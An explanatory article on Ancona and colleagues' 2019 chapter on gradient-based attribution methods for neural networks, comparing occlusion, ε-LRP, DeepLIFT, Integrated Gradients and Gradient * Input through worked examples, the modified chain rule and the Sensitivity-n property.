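# "Gradient-Based Attribution Methods" by Ancona, Ceolini, Öztireli and Gross (2019)

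## The chapter and the methods it set out to compare

*Gradient-Based Attribution Methods* (2019) is a book chapter by Marco Ancona, Enea Ceolini, Cengiz Öztireli and Markus Gross on explaining the output of a neural network. An attribution method takes a single prediction, such as that a photograph shows a dog, and gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed. A gradient-based method calculates those numbers from derivatives, which engineers also use to train the network. Between 2013 and 2017 researchers proposed several attribution methods, each with its own formula and reasoning, and it was hard to tell how they were related.

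Springer published the chapter in September 2019 in *Explainable AI: Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning*, volume 11700 of its Lecture Notes in Computer Science. It is the ninth of 22 chapters, on pages 169 to 191, in the part on explaining the decisions of AI systems. Four of the book's five editors (Wojciech Samek, Grégoire Montavon, Klaus-Robert Müller and Andrea Vedaldi) had helped invent attribution methods.

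In the abstract, Ancona, Ceolini, Öztireli and Gross note that people still debate what an explanation is, and that few had compared explanation methods from a theoretical perspective. They set out to discuss the theoretical properties of several methods and to show that these share "the same idea of using the gradient information as a descriptive factor". They also plan to discuss the methods' strengths and limitations and compare them with the alternatives.

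Only the chapter's abstract, two footnotes and reference list are free to read, and Springer sells the rest. So the definitions and formulas below come mostly from *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a free paper that the same four people presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018.

### Networks, gradients and attributions

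A neural network is a function that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or a code for each word, and outputs numbers, such as a score for each class of object. In between are layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, adds a constant called a bias, and puts the result through a fixed curve called a nonlinearity. One popular nonlinearity is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Another is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Without nonlinearities, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, which would be easy to explain because each input's contribution would be its weight times its value.

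The gradient is the list of derivatives of an output, one for each input. Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, starts at the output and works back through the layers, multiplying by each weight and by the slope of each nonlinearity, and adding the results where several routes lead to the same unit. A single backward pass gives the derivatives for every input. Engineers train a network by adjusting its weights using the derivatives of its error with respect to those weights, whereas for attribution they keep the weights fixed and take the derivatives of an output with respect to the input.

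A network with one unit can illustrate this. Let the output be $S = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$, with inputs $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$. The weighted sum is 5, so the output is 5. The ReLU has slope 1 at 5, so the gradient is 2 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$.

Ancona and colleagues define attribution for a network that takes $N$ input features $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and produces $C$ outputs $S_1(x), \dots, S_C(x)$. For one chosen output $c$, usually the score of the correct class, an attribution method gives each feature a number $R_i^c$, its contribution to $S_c$. Arranged in the shape of the input, these numbers make a heatmap, usually with red for features that raise the output and blue for features that lower it. For colour photographs, they summed the attributions over each pixel's three colour channels, and for film reviews, they summed them over all the numbers that encode a word. The terminology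 is inconsistent. The online textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists seven names for such methods, including "sensitivity map" and "feature relevance".

The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* (2017) points out that working out causes in a complex system is far from obvious, even when the relationship between inputs and outputs is fully known and deterministic. That relationship is known for a neural network, since anyone who has the network can compute its output for any input. Even the one-unit network has this problem. It is reasonable to say that $x_1$ contributed 6, its weight times its value, but also that it contributed 5, the amount the output drops when $x_1$ goes to zero.

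### Six proposals in four years

The second answer is the idea behind occlusion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier was locating the object or just using its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball in the picture stayed visible, the top prediction became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the classification was most sensitive to the wheel.

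The grey square is only one way of hiding something. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a 2014 variant by Zhou and colleagues that uses a patch of random pixels instead. The size of the patch matters too: when Ancona and colleagues tried several sizes on one image, only the bigger patches gave a map focused on the main subject. For their own comparison they used the simplest version, which they call Occlusion-1. It sets one feature at a time to zero and records the drop in output:

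$$R_i^c(x) = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[x_i = 0]})$$

Here $x_{[x_i=0]}$ is the input with feature $i$ replaced by zero. Using zero as the baseline for an absent feature is convenient but needs justification.

Saliency maps appeared a month after occlusion. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network isn't linear, but near any given image it is approximately a linear function whose weights are the gradient. So they computed the gradient of the class score, which takes one backward pass, and mapped its absolute value at each pixel (the largest across the colour channels). To test the maps, they used them to outline objects and entered the results in the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet image-recognition contest. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9%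 for the winner, which is respectable for a network trained only on image labels, not object locations.

A saliency map measures something slightly different from contribution. Simonyan and his co-authors describe the large derivatives as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. Samek and Müller (2019) object in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the volume's introductory chapter, that this explains a change in the prediction rather than the prediction itself. Taking the absolute value also hides whether a pixel counts for or against the class, which is why Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison.

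Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) in 2015. They described it as a way to divide the output score among the inputs, rather than starting from derivatives. The algorithm first gives the chosen output "relevance" equal to its score and every other output zero. It then splits each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their weighted activations (each unit's activation times the weight of its connection), and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. In the version called ε-LRP, a small number ε in the denominator prevents extremely large values when a unit's total is near zero. Samek and Müller, who both worked on LRP, say that it does not rely on gradients and so avoids some of their problems. For ε-LRP that is at least debatable, because Ancona and his co-authors later rewrote it as backpropagation with a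 modified chain rule.

In 2016 Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues proposed Gradient * Input as a way to get sharper maps. The method keeps the sign of each derivative and multiplies it by the value of the feature:

$$R_i^c = x_i \, \partial_i S_c(x)$$

Here $\partial_i S_c(x)$ is the derivative of the output with respect to feature $i$, taken at the input $x$. In the one-unit network this gives 6 and −1, which add up to the output of 5. The maps often look sharper, but multiplying by the image also puts the image into the map, and Ancona and colleagues note that nobody had established how much of the sharpness came from the original picture.

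DeepLIFT, also from Shrikumar's group, followed in 2017. It compares two runs of the network, one on the actual input and one on a baseline that the user picks, often all zeros. The baseline run supplies a reference activation for every unit. A backward pass then distributes the difference between the two outputs, much as LRP distributes the output itself. Under the "Rescale" rule, each unit's share depends on how much its weighted activation differs from the reference. The DeepLIFT paper contains a second rule, "RevealCancel", which Ancona and his co-authors did not analyse.

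Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan published Integrated Gradients the same year. It also uses a baseline, written $\bar{x}$, but it goes back to ordinary derivatives and averages them along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$R_i^c = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \partial_i S_c\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\big) \, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point in the large brackets moves from the baseline to the input. One reason to average the gradients is saturation. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* explains that the gradient at the input can be tiny even when the network depends heavily on a feature. The attributions also add up to the output minus the output at the baseline, which Sundararajan and his co-authors call completeness. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives 6 and −1 in the one-unit network, the same as Gradient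 * Input. Occlusion-1 gives 5 and −1, which add up to 4, although the output is 5. The methods disagree even on a network with a single ReLU, so it's not surprising that they disagree on networks with millions of weights.

Ancona and colleagues analysed four of these (Gradient * Input, Integrated Gradients, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule) and kept Occlusion-1 as an outside comparison. They wanted methods that work across many kinds of network and show evidence both for and against an output. The first requirement ruled out Grad-CAM, which only works for convolutional networks (the standard design for images), and Guided Backpropagation, which needs ReLUs. The second ruled out Deep Taylor Decomposition, a relative of LRP that produces only positive attributions.

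### What the methods cost

Occlusion is slow because it needs one forward pass for every feature, plus one for the unaltered input. The network that Zeiler and Fergus studied takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so Occlusion-1 would have to run it more than 50,000 times to explain one image. Larger patches require fewer passes but produce a coarser map. More careful versions are even slower. Ancona and colleagues cite a 2017 perturbation method that can take hours on a single image.

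Gradient * Input and ε-LRP need one forward and one backward pass, however many features there are. DeepLIFT adds a forward pass for the baseline. Integrated Gradients needs more passes because in practice it approximates the integral by computing the gradient at a number of points along the line, but that number doesn't grow with the number of features either. For a large image, these methods take far less computation than methods whose number of passes grows with the number of features, which is a big part of why people use gradients despite their drawbacks.

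Scores from the backward-pass methods are harder to interpret than those from Occlusion-1. An Occlusion-1 score is the amount the output falls when a given pixel is set to zero. Ancona and colleagues concede that the results of the backward-pass methods are hard to relate directly to any change in the output. A heatmap made in a fraction of a second may look convincing, but it's less clear what its values measure.

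### Judging heatmaps by eye

By 2017 there were many methods and no good way to choose between them. Ancona and colleagues blamed this on slightly different formulations of the problem, methods that did not fit every type of network, and the lack of a common benchmark. In practice, people often judged the methods by which heatmaps seemed best to them.

Heatmaps are hard to evaluate because nobody knows what the right one looks like. If a map highlights something strange, the method may have failed, or the network may really be using the strange thing. Samek and Müller describe a winning entry in the PASCAL VOC image-recognition competition that recognised horses by a copyright watermark, because many of the horse photographs in the dataset carried one. The correct heatmap for that classifier highlights the watermark, but a person expecting to see a horse would probably prefer a worse method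 that happened to outline the animal. Judging by eye therefore favours maps that match human expectations over maps that show what the network uses.

Quantifying the judgement doesn't necessarily help. In the popular "pointing game" test, a heatmap scores well if its most relevant point lies on the object. Samek and Müller point out that this assumes the network relies on the object, so an accurate map of the horse classifier would fail. The localisation contest that Simonyan and his co-authors entered has the same weakness when treated as a test of explanations.

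Ancona and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients and Occlusion-1 on a network with sigmoid units that reads handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, Integrated Gradients puts high attributions on the empty space in the middle, and Occlusion-1 does not. Many people would prefer the Integrated Gradients map, because it is less scattered and a hole in the middle is a sensible reason to call something a zero. To test the maps, they set pixels to zero one at a time, starting with those that each method ranked highest, and watched the output. Background pixels had the value −1, so setting one to zero turned it grey, which is how an empty pixel could affect the output. At first, changing the pixels ranked highest by Occlusion-1 changed the output faster, but after about 20 pixels, those ranked highest by Integrated Gradients had the larger effect. They interpreted this to mean that Occlusion-1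 is better at explaining each pixel in isolation and Integrated Gradients is better at capturing the combined effect of many pixels. This difference can't be seen by looking at the two maps, and they went on to measure it with a property called Sensitivity-n.

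## The 2018 framework: one backward pass, different derivatives

The same four people first presented the framework in a shorter paper, *A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017). They showed that ε-LRP and DeepLIFT amount to ordinary backpropagation with a different derivative at each nonlinearity. They also tested six methods, including saliency maps, by removing features in order of attribution and watching how the output changed. Occlusion-1 was best at finding the few most important features, though they acknowledged that this was natural because the test also occludes features. Saliency maps identified unimportant features well but important ones poorly.

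After the November 2017 version, Ancona and colleagues dropped saliency maps from the comparison, turned their remarks about when the methods coincide into formal propositions, and added Sensitivity-n. They presented the revised version as a poster at ICLR in 2018.

### The modified chain rule

Ordinary backpropagation multiplies the weights and slopes along each route from an input to the output, then adds up the routes. Ancona and colleagues keep the weights and the sum, but replace each slope $f'(z)$ with another function, $g(z)$:

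$$\frac{\partial^g x_c}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{P_{ic}} \Big( \prod w \prod g(z) \Big)$$

Here $f$ is a nonlinearity, $z$ is the weighted sum plus bias that goes into it, and $P_{ic}$ is the set of routes from input $i$ to output $c$. If $g = f'$, this is the ordinary derivative. The four methods then differ in only two places:

| Method | Multiply by | Function used at each nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|
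| Gradient * Input | $x_i$ | $f'(z)$ |
| ε-LRP | $x_i$ | $f(z)/z$ |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | $x_i - \bar{x}_i$ | $\dfrac{f(z) - f(\bar{z})}{z - \bar{z}}$ |
| Integrated Gradients | $x_i - \bar{x}_i$ | $f'(z)$, with the resulting gradient averaged along the line from the baseline |

The $\bar{z}$ in the DeepLIFT row is the value of $z$ when the network runs on the baseline. All three functions are slopes. The derivative $f'(z)$ is the slope of the curve at $z$, and DeepLIFT's function is the slope of the line between the points on the curve for the baseline and the actual input. The function for ε-LRP is the slope of the line from the origin to the point for the actual input, which is a strange choice if the curve doesn't pass through the origin.

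The ε-LRP row is Proposition 1 of the paper, and the proof is by induction from the output downwards. Start with the top layer. The output unit's relevance is its own value, $f(z_c)$, and the LRP rule gives each unit $j$ below it the fraction $w_{jc} x_j / z_c$, where $w_{jc}$ is the weight from $j$ to $c$. So unit $j$ gets

$$r_j = f(z_c)\,\frac{w_{jc}\,x_j}{z_c} = x_j \cdot w_{jc}\,\frac{f(z_c)}{z_c}$$

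which is $x_j$ times the modified derivative. Now suppose that the same is true of every unit $i$ in some layer, so that $r_i = x_i \, \partial^g S_c / \partial x_i$. A unit $j$ one layer down collects its share from each of them:

$$r_j = \sum_i \frac{w_{ji}\,x_j}{z_i}\, r_i = x_j \sum_i w_{ji}\,\frac{f(z_i)}{z_i}\,\frac{\partial^g S_c}{\partial x_i} = x_j\,\frac{\partial^g S_c}{\partial x_j}$$

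The middle step works because $x_i$ is $f(z_i)$. Repeating it down to the input proves the proposition. The proof assumes that the stabiliser ε is small enough to ignore and that biases can absorb some of the relevance.

Proposition 2, which covers the DeepLIFT row, is easier to prove because Shrikumar's group had already defined DeepLIFT with "multipliers" that follow the same chain rule as derivatives. The multiplier of a weighted sum is the weight, and the multiplier of a nonlinearity is the change in its output divided by the change in its input, so Ancona and colleagues only had to match up the terms.

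### When the methods coincide

Proposition 3 gives two cases in which ε-LRP is equivalent to another method. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, it equals Gradient * Input, because a ReLU's ratio $f(z)/z$ is the same as its slope: 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when $z$ is negative. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) had already credited this result, up to a scaling factor, to two papers from 2016.

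ε-LRP also equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and every nonlinearity passes through the origin, as ReLU does. So does tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Feed zeros into such a network and every unit in it stays at zero, so $\bar{z}$ and $f(\bar{z})$ disappear from DeepLIFT's formula and leave $f(z)/z$.

The one-unit network from earlier, with $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$ and a zero baseline, shows why the conditions matter. Each cell gives the attributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ for a different version of the unit:

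| | ReLU$(2x_1 - x_2)$ | ReLU$(2x_1 - x_2 - 2)$ | tanh$(2x_1 - x_2)$ | sigmoid$(2x_1 - x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 5 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gradient * Input | 6, −1 | 6, −1 | 0.001, −0.0002 | 0.04, −0.007 |
| ε-LRP | 6, −1 | 6, −1 | 1.2, −0.2 | 1.19, −0.20 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 6, −1 | 3.6, −0.6 | 1.2, −0.2 | 0.59, −0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6, −1 | 3.6, −0.6 | 1.2, −0.2 | 0.59, −0.10 |

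With a plain ReLU, all four methods agree. Adding a bias of −2 makes ε-LRP differ from DeepLIFT. The ε-LRP scores add up to 5 although the output is 3, because ε-LRP assigns the remaining −2 to the bias. With tanh, Gradient * Input is close to zero because the curve is almost flat at 5, while the other three methods agree. With a sigmoid, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT differ again because a sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is 0. ε-LRP distributes the whole output of 0.99, while DeepLIFT distributes only the increase from 0.5.

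The sigmoid causes a much bigger problem when $z$ is near zero. At $z = 0.01$ the output is about 0.5025, so ε-LRP uses a ratio of about 50, although the slope is 0.25. At $z = -0.01$ the ratio is about −50, so a tiny change in $z$ can flip the sign of everything that passes through the unit. Only the stabiliser limits the size of the ratio. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to give meaningful results with sigmoids and with softplus, a smoothed ReLU that also misses the origin. They suspected that these huge ratios were the reason, since the attributions were concentrated on a few features. Tanh doesn't have this problem because its ratio approaches 1, its slope at the origin, as $z$ approaches zero, so whether ε-LRP can be called a gradient method depends on the network.

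DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients agree in every column, but only because there is a single nonlinearity. DeepLIFT's function is the average slope of the nonlinearity between the baseline and the input, which for one unit equals the average gradient that Integrated Gradients computes. With several layers, DeepLIFT multiplies the average slopes together, which generally does not give the average of their product, so the two methods can differ. Ancona and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a one-step approximation of Integrated Gradients and rely on experiments to judge how good the approximation is.

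### Where DeepLIFT breaks

The approximation can go badly wrong if the network multiplies signals together. This is common in networks for text. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network, for example, reads a sequence one item at a time and uses "gates", which are units whose outputs multiply other signals to let them through or block them. The paper has a small example:

$$h(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

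At the input $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 2$, both ReLUs output 2, so the result is 4. The result at the zero baseline is 0, so completeness requires the attributions to add up to 4.

For DeepLIFT, the first ReLU's input goes from −1 to 2 while its output goes from 0 to 2, so $g$ is 2/3. For the second ReLU, $g$ is 1. The framework keeps the ordinary derivative for the multiplication, which for each factor is the value of the other factor, here 2. So $x_1$ gets $3 \times 2/3 \times 2 = 4$ and $x_2$ gets $2 \times 1 \times 2 = 4$. The total is 8, twice the output, because each factor gets credit for the whole product.

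Integrated Gradients follows the line from (0, 0) to (3, 2). On the first third of the line, $x_1$ is below 1 and the derivatives are zero. On the rest, the derivative for $x_1$ grows as $2\alpha$ and the derivative for $x_2$ grows as $3\alpha - 1$:

$$R_1 = 3\int_{1/3}^{1} 2\alpha \, d\alpha = \frac{8}{3}, \qquad R_2 = 2\int_{1/3}^{1} (3\alpha - 1)\, d\alpha = \frac{4}{3}$$

These add up to 4, as they should. The modified chain rule's treatment of products violates completeness, which was one of DeepLIFT's design goals, although Shrikumar's group had only given rules for weighted sums and single-input nonlinearities. A different rule for products can restore completeness.

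### Local and global attribution

All four methods multiply some kind of derivative by the feature's value, or by its distance from the baseline. Earlier researchers had mostly justified this by pointing to sharper heatmaps. Ancona and colleagues think a better reason is that the multiplication makes the attribution global, meaning that it describes a feature's effect on the output compared with a baseline. A local attribution describes only how the output would respond to a tiny change in the feature.

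Their example is a model of the money that two investments return:

$$C(x_1, x_2) = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

Suppose someone has put 100,000 into the first investment and 1,000 into the second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment is a much better place to put more money. But the first contributed 105,000 to their capital and the second 10,000. (The paper misprints the 10,000 as 1,000.) Both measures are correct, but it would be a mistake to use one for the other's purpose. Saliency maps are local, while Occlusion-1 and the four gradient-based methods in the comparison are global.

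Occlusion-1 even fits the same mould. It equals the feature's value times the average derivative as that feature alone goes from zero to its actual value and the others stay put:

$$R_i^c(x) = x_i \int_0^1 \partial_i S_c\big(x_{[x_i = \alpha x_i]}\big)\, d\alpha$$

Occlusion-1 and zero-baseline Integrated Gradients differ in their paths, because Occlusion-1 moves a single feature while Integrated Gradients moves all of them at once.

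The investment example is a bit too easy because the model is linear, so every global method gives the same answer. In a nonlinear network, Gradient * Input still uses the derivative at a single point, and multiplying it by the feature's value gives a reliable effect only if the derivative stays about the same as the feature goes to zero. In the tanh column above, the derivative changes, and the supposedly global attribution is almost zero.

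### Sensitivity-n

If an attribution is supposed to be a feature's effect on the output, then removing several features should change the output by the sum of their attributions. This is the idea of Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set $S$ of exactly $n$ features,

$$\sum_{i \in S} R_i^c(x) = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[x_S = 0]})$$

where $x_{[x_S=0]}$ is the input with all the features in the set at zero. (An appendix to the paper defends zero as the stand-in for absence.) Occlusion-1 satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition. When $n$ equals $N$, the total number of features, the property is completeness, so Integrated Gradients satisfies it, and so does DeepLIFT in networks without multiplications.

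Ideally a method would satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$, but no method can do this even for the one-unit ReLU network. Sensitivity-1 requires the Occlusion-1 scores, 5 and −1, which add up to 4, but Sensitivity-2 requires a total of 5. The two requirements conflict because one number per feature can't represent how the features interact.

Proposition 4 states that the methods all satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$ if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. To see that linearity is sufficient, suppose the output is $\sum_i a_i x_i + b$. Every method then gives feature $i$ the attribution $a_i x_i$, and removing any set of features lowers the output by exactly the sum of their attributions.

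In proving the other direction, Ancona and colleagues wrongly assume that every nonlinear model contains two features that interact. The model $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is nonlinear, but its features don't interact. Occlusion-1 and Integrated Gradients both give them attributions of $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ and pass for every $n$, while Gradient * Input gives double those values and fails. So an individual method can pass on nonlinear models if their features don't interact. This hardly matters in practice, since people use deep networks largely because they capture interactions.

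### Measuring it

Since no method can pass for every $n$ on a realistic network, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one comes. For a given input and $n$, they picked 100 random sets of $n$ features. For each set, they summed the attributions and measured how much the output changed when they zeroed those features. They then computed the correlation between the two across the 100 sets, averaged it over about 1,000 inputs, and repeated this for a range of $n$. This test is less strict than the definition, because a method whose attributions were all exactly double the correct values would still get a correlation of 1.

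They ran it on four datasets:

- For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they trained a plain network with two hidden layers of 512 units and a convolutional one, each in four versions: ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus. Accuracy was between 97.9% and 99.1%.
- For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they trained a convolutional network that reached 80.5%.
- For larger photographs they took Inception V3, an existing image classifier, and 1,000 images like those in ImageNet, of which it classified 95.9% correctly.
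- For IMDB film reviews they trained a shallow network and an LSTM to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Both reached 87.3%.

In every experiment, Occlusion-1 did best for very small sets of features and got steadily worse as $n$ grew. On simple models it still did fairly well for medium-sized sets. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT better captured the combined effect of many features, so Ancona and colleagues recommend them for that purpose, along with LRP where the nonlinearities suit it. These results fit the earlier digit example.

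Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT gave very similar results almost everywhere, which suggests that DeepLIFT is a good, faster substitute. The exception was the LSTM, where DeepLIFT did much worse, as expected from the product example. ε-LRP matched Gradient * Input on the ReLU networks and failed on those with sigmoid or softplus. Leila Arras and colleagues had adapted LRP to LSTMs with some success, but their version no longer fits the modified chain rule. Gradient * Input was sometimes the closest of the gradient methods to Occlusion-1, for instance on the plain MNIST network with tanh.

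On the shallow IMDB network, all the methods agreed and the correlation was near its maximum for almost every $n$. By Proposition 4, that network behaves almost linearly, so each word adds or subtracts about the same amount whatever the words around it. On Inception V3, by contrast, all the gradient-based methods were poor at identifying whether a pixel counted for or against the class, and their heatmaps were full of fine-grained noise. This is discouraging because Inception V3 was the most complex image network in the test and the one for which Occlusion-1 takes the most computation.

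### From formula to software

The modified chain rule also made the methods easier to program. Libraries such as Google's TensorFlow do backpropagation automatically and let the user replace the derivative of any operation, so there is no need to rewrite the network layer by layer. For ε-LRP, the paper includes a five-line function that multiplies the incoming gradient by the nonlinearity's output and divides it by the nonlinearity's input plus ε. The programmer registers this function in place of the usual derivative, computes the gradient in TensorFlow as normal, and multiplies it by the input.

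Ancona and colleagues released a library, DeepExplain, that works this way. It also offers occlusion and a sampling method for Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over the possible orders of adding features. In line with the paper's warnings, the documentation on Ecosyste.ms recommends ε-LRP only with ReLU or tanh and advises against DeepLIFT on LSTMs. The library runs Integrated Gradients with 100 steps by default, so DeepLIFT can take much less computation. It officially supports only TensorFlow 1, which makes it awkward to use now.

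DeepLIFT's developers partly accept the reformulation. In the FAQ of Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, they describe DeepExplain as identical to the Rescale rule for the architectures in their paper, but say that their other rule, RevealCancel, is hard to implement by overriding derivatives. For networks that multiply signals, they recommend DeepExplainer from the SHAP library, which computes attributions based on Shapley values. Ancona's work inspired DeepExplainer, but DeepExplainer uses a different rule for products that preserves completeness.

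The formulation is also in Captum, Meta's library for explaining models written in PyTorch, the main alternative to TensorFlow. piwheels' *captum* page dates version 0.1.0 to October 2019 and version 0.9.0 to April 2026. The documentation for Captum's *DeepLift* cites Ancona and colleagues for the "gradient formulation" and uses their terms for a setting that controls multiplication by the input, local when it is off and global when it is on. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* describes infidelity, a test of explanations also in the library, as a more general version of Sensitivity-n that takes less computation.

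Captum's current DeepLIFT code replaces the derivative of each nonlinearity with the change in output divided by the change in input, as in Proposition 2. If the change in input is almost zero, it uses the ordinary derivative to avoid dividing by zero. For products, it uses SHAP's rule, which splits the credit symmetrically between the two factors. On the paper's failure case, this gives 2 + 2 = 4, so completeness holds again, but Integrated Gradients still splits the 4 differently, into 8/3 and 4/3.

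## What the 2019 chapter adds on saturation, baselines and method properties

### From research paper to book chapter

The reference lists give a rough idea of how the chapter differs from the 2018 paper. Ancona and colleagues kept 24 of the paper's 32 references and dropped eight, including the sources for all four test datasets. They added the 2018 paper itself and 13 other works. Two of those 13 are about what it means for a model to be interpretable, and two others introduced SHAP and LIME. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour near the input. Several are about problems with gradients or heatmaps, such as shattered gradients, heatmaps that change when the image barely does, and methods that fail "sanity checks".

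The chapter's abstract also omits Sensitivity-n and the tests on images and text, which end the 2018 abstract. The chapter therefore probably has fewer experiments and more discussion, but this is a guess, since a chapter can drop a dataset's citation and keep the results. The arguments below on saturation and baselines come from the 2018 paper and other works.

### Saturated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate saturation with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

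$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$, the output is 1 higher than at a baseline of $x = 0$. There is only one feature, so it should get an attribution of 1.

Gradient * Input gives 0 because the curve is flat at 2. ε-LRP also gives 0, because the ReLU outputs 0 there, so its ratio $f(z)/z$ is 0 and all the relevance goes to the constant 1 in the formula. Integrated Gradients gives the right answer, 1. The slope is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the average is 1/2, and $2 \times 1/2 = 1$. DeepLIFT gives the same answer in one step. The ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, a slope of 1/2. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so the attribution is again $2 \times 1/2$.

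Sundararajan and his co-authors turned this into a requirement that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. They say DeepLIFT and LRP both avoid flat regions by taking large steps. But ε-LRP, as Ancona and colleagues formulate it, fails on this example because it does not account for the ReLU's state on the baseline.

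Occlusion-1 also gives 1 here, but it can fail under saturation when features are redundant. Suppose the network is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ and both inputs are 1. Either input alone brings the output to 1, so removing one at a time doesn't change the output, and Occlusion-1 gives both 0. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT give each 0.5.

### Shattered gradients

Gradients can also be unreliable when they are large. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) plotted the derivative of untrained single-input ReLU networks at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring points had similar derivatives and the graph resembled a random walk. With 24 layers it resembled white noise, so the derivative at one point barely helped predict the derivative at the next. They proved that in ordinary fully connected ReLU networks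 with suitable random weights, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer, falling to about one in 17 million after 24 layers.

Shattering is a different problem from saturation because the typical size of the derivative stays the same throughout. Saturation makes an attribution too small, which a method that considers the whole range between baseline and input can fix, while shattering makes the attribution erratic. Averaging over many points helps, but it takes more points when the gradient changes quickly. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was so nonlinear. If the attributions don't add up to the change in output, as completeness requires, the approximation needs more steps.

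It's unclear how much of the noise in a trained network's heatmap comes from shattering. Ancona and colleagues may attribute the noisy Inception V3 heatmaps in the 2018 paper to it, since they cite this work. But the theory covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network trains. Shortcuts that let signals skip layers also reduce it. With such shortcuts and suitable rescaling, the correlation falls only with the square root of the depth.

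Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, also link shattering to noisy heatmaps. They followed the output along a 200-step path from a baseline to each of 100 ImageNet pictures. It was flat at first, then changed rapidly, then levelled off. The gradient spikes were noisier in the flat parts. Integrated Gradients addresses saturation by adding up gradients along the whole path, so it includes these spikes even though the output hardly changes there.

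Their remedy is to divide the change in output at each step among the pixels, in nearly equal shares unless some gradients are especially large. Across eleven image networks, the resulting maps matched the objects' locations about 24% better than the next-best method's and were about 47 times as stable when the input changed slightly. But the average lead was only 0.44% on tests that hide or reveal pixels in order of attribution. Those tests use only the ranking of the pixels, so they miss some improvements, but there is little sign that the new method is better at finding the pixels the network relies on. Oddly, the shares are always positive, so two pixels can't count in opposite directions at the same step, and even a pixel that doesn't affect the output gets a share.

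### Why there has to be a baseline

People usually judge a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. In an appendix to the 2018 paper, Ancona and colleagues point out that this is hard with a neural network, which generally can't run with a feature missing unless someone retrains it. The user has to simulate absence with some other value, which could also occur in real data. If black stands for "absent", nothing distinguishes a missing pixel from a black one. Every method that multiplies by $x_i - \bar{x}_i$ then gives black pixels an attribution of exactly zero, even when they form the object in the picture, such as a crow.

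An alternative is to average over plausible values for the missing feature. Ancona et al. reject this as extremely slow, only marginally better than a fixed value, and limited to images. They defend a baseline of zero, arguing that an all-zero input is roughly neutral because the output is often near zero even in networks with biases. They call the choice "reasonable, although arbitrary", which seems right.

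Sundararajan and his co-authors want a baseline to contain no signal as well as give a near-zero output, and suggest a black image for photographs and an all-zero embedding for words. They note that a near-zero output isn't enough, because someone could very slightly alter a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. With that picture as the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope.

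### The same picture in a different encoding

Zero can mean different things depending on how the data are encoded. Zero was grey in the 2018 paper's digit example, but it is black in many other experiments.

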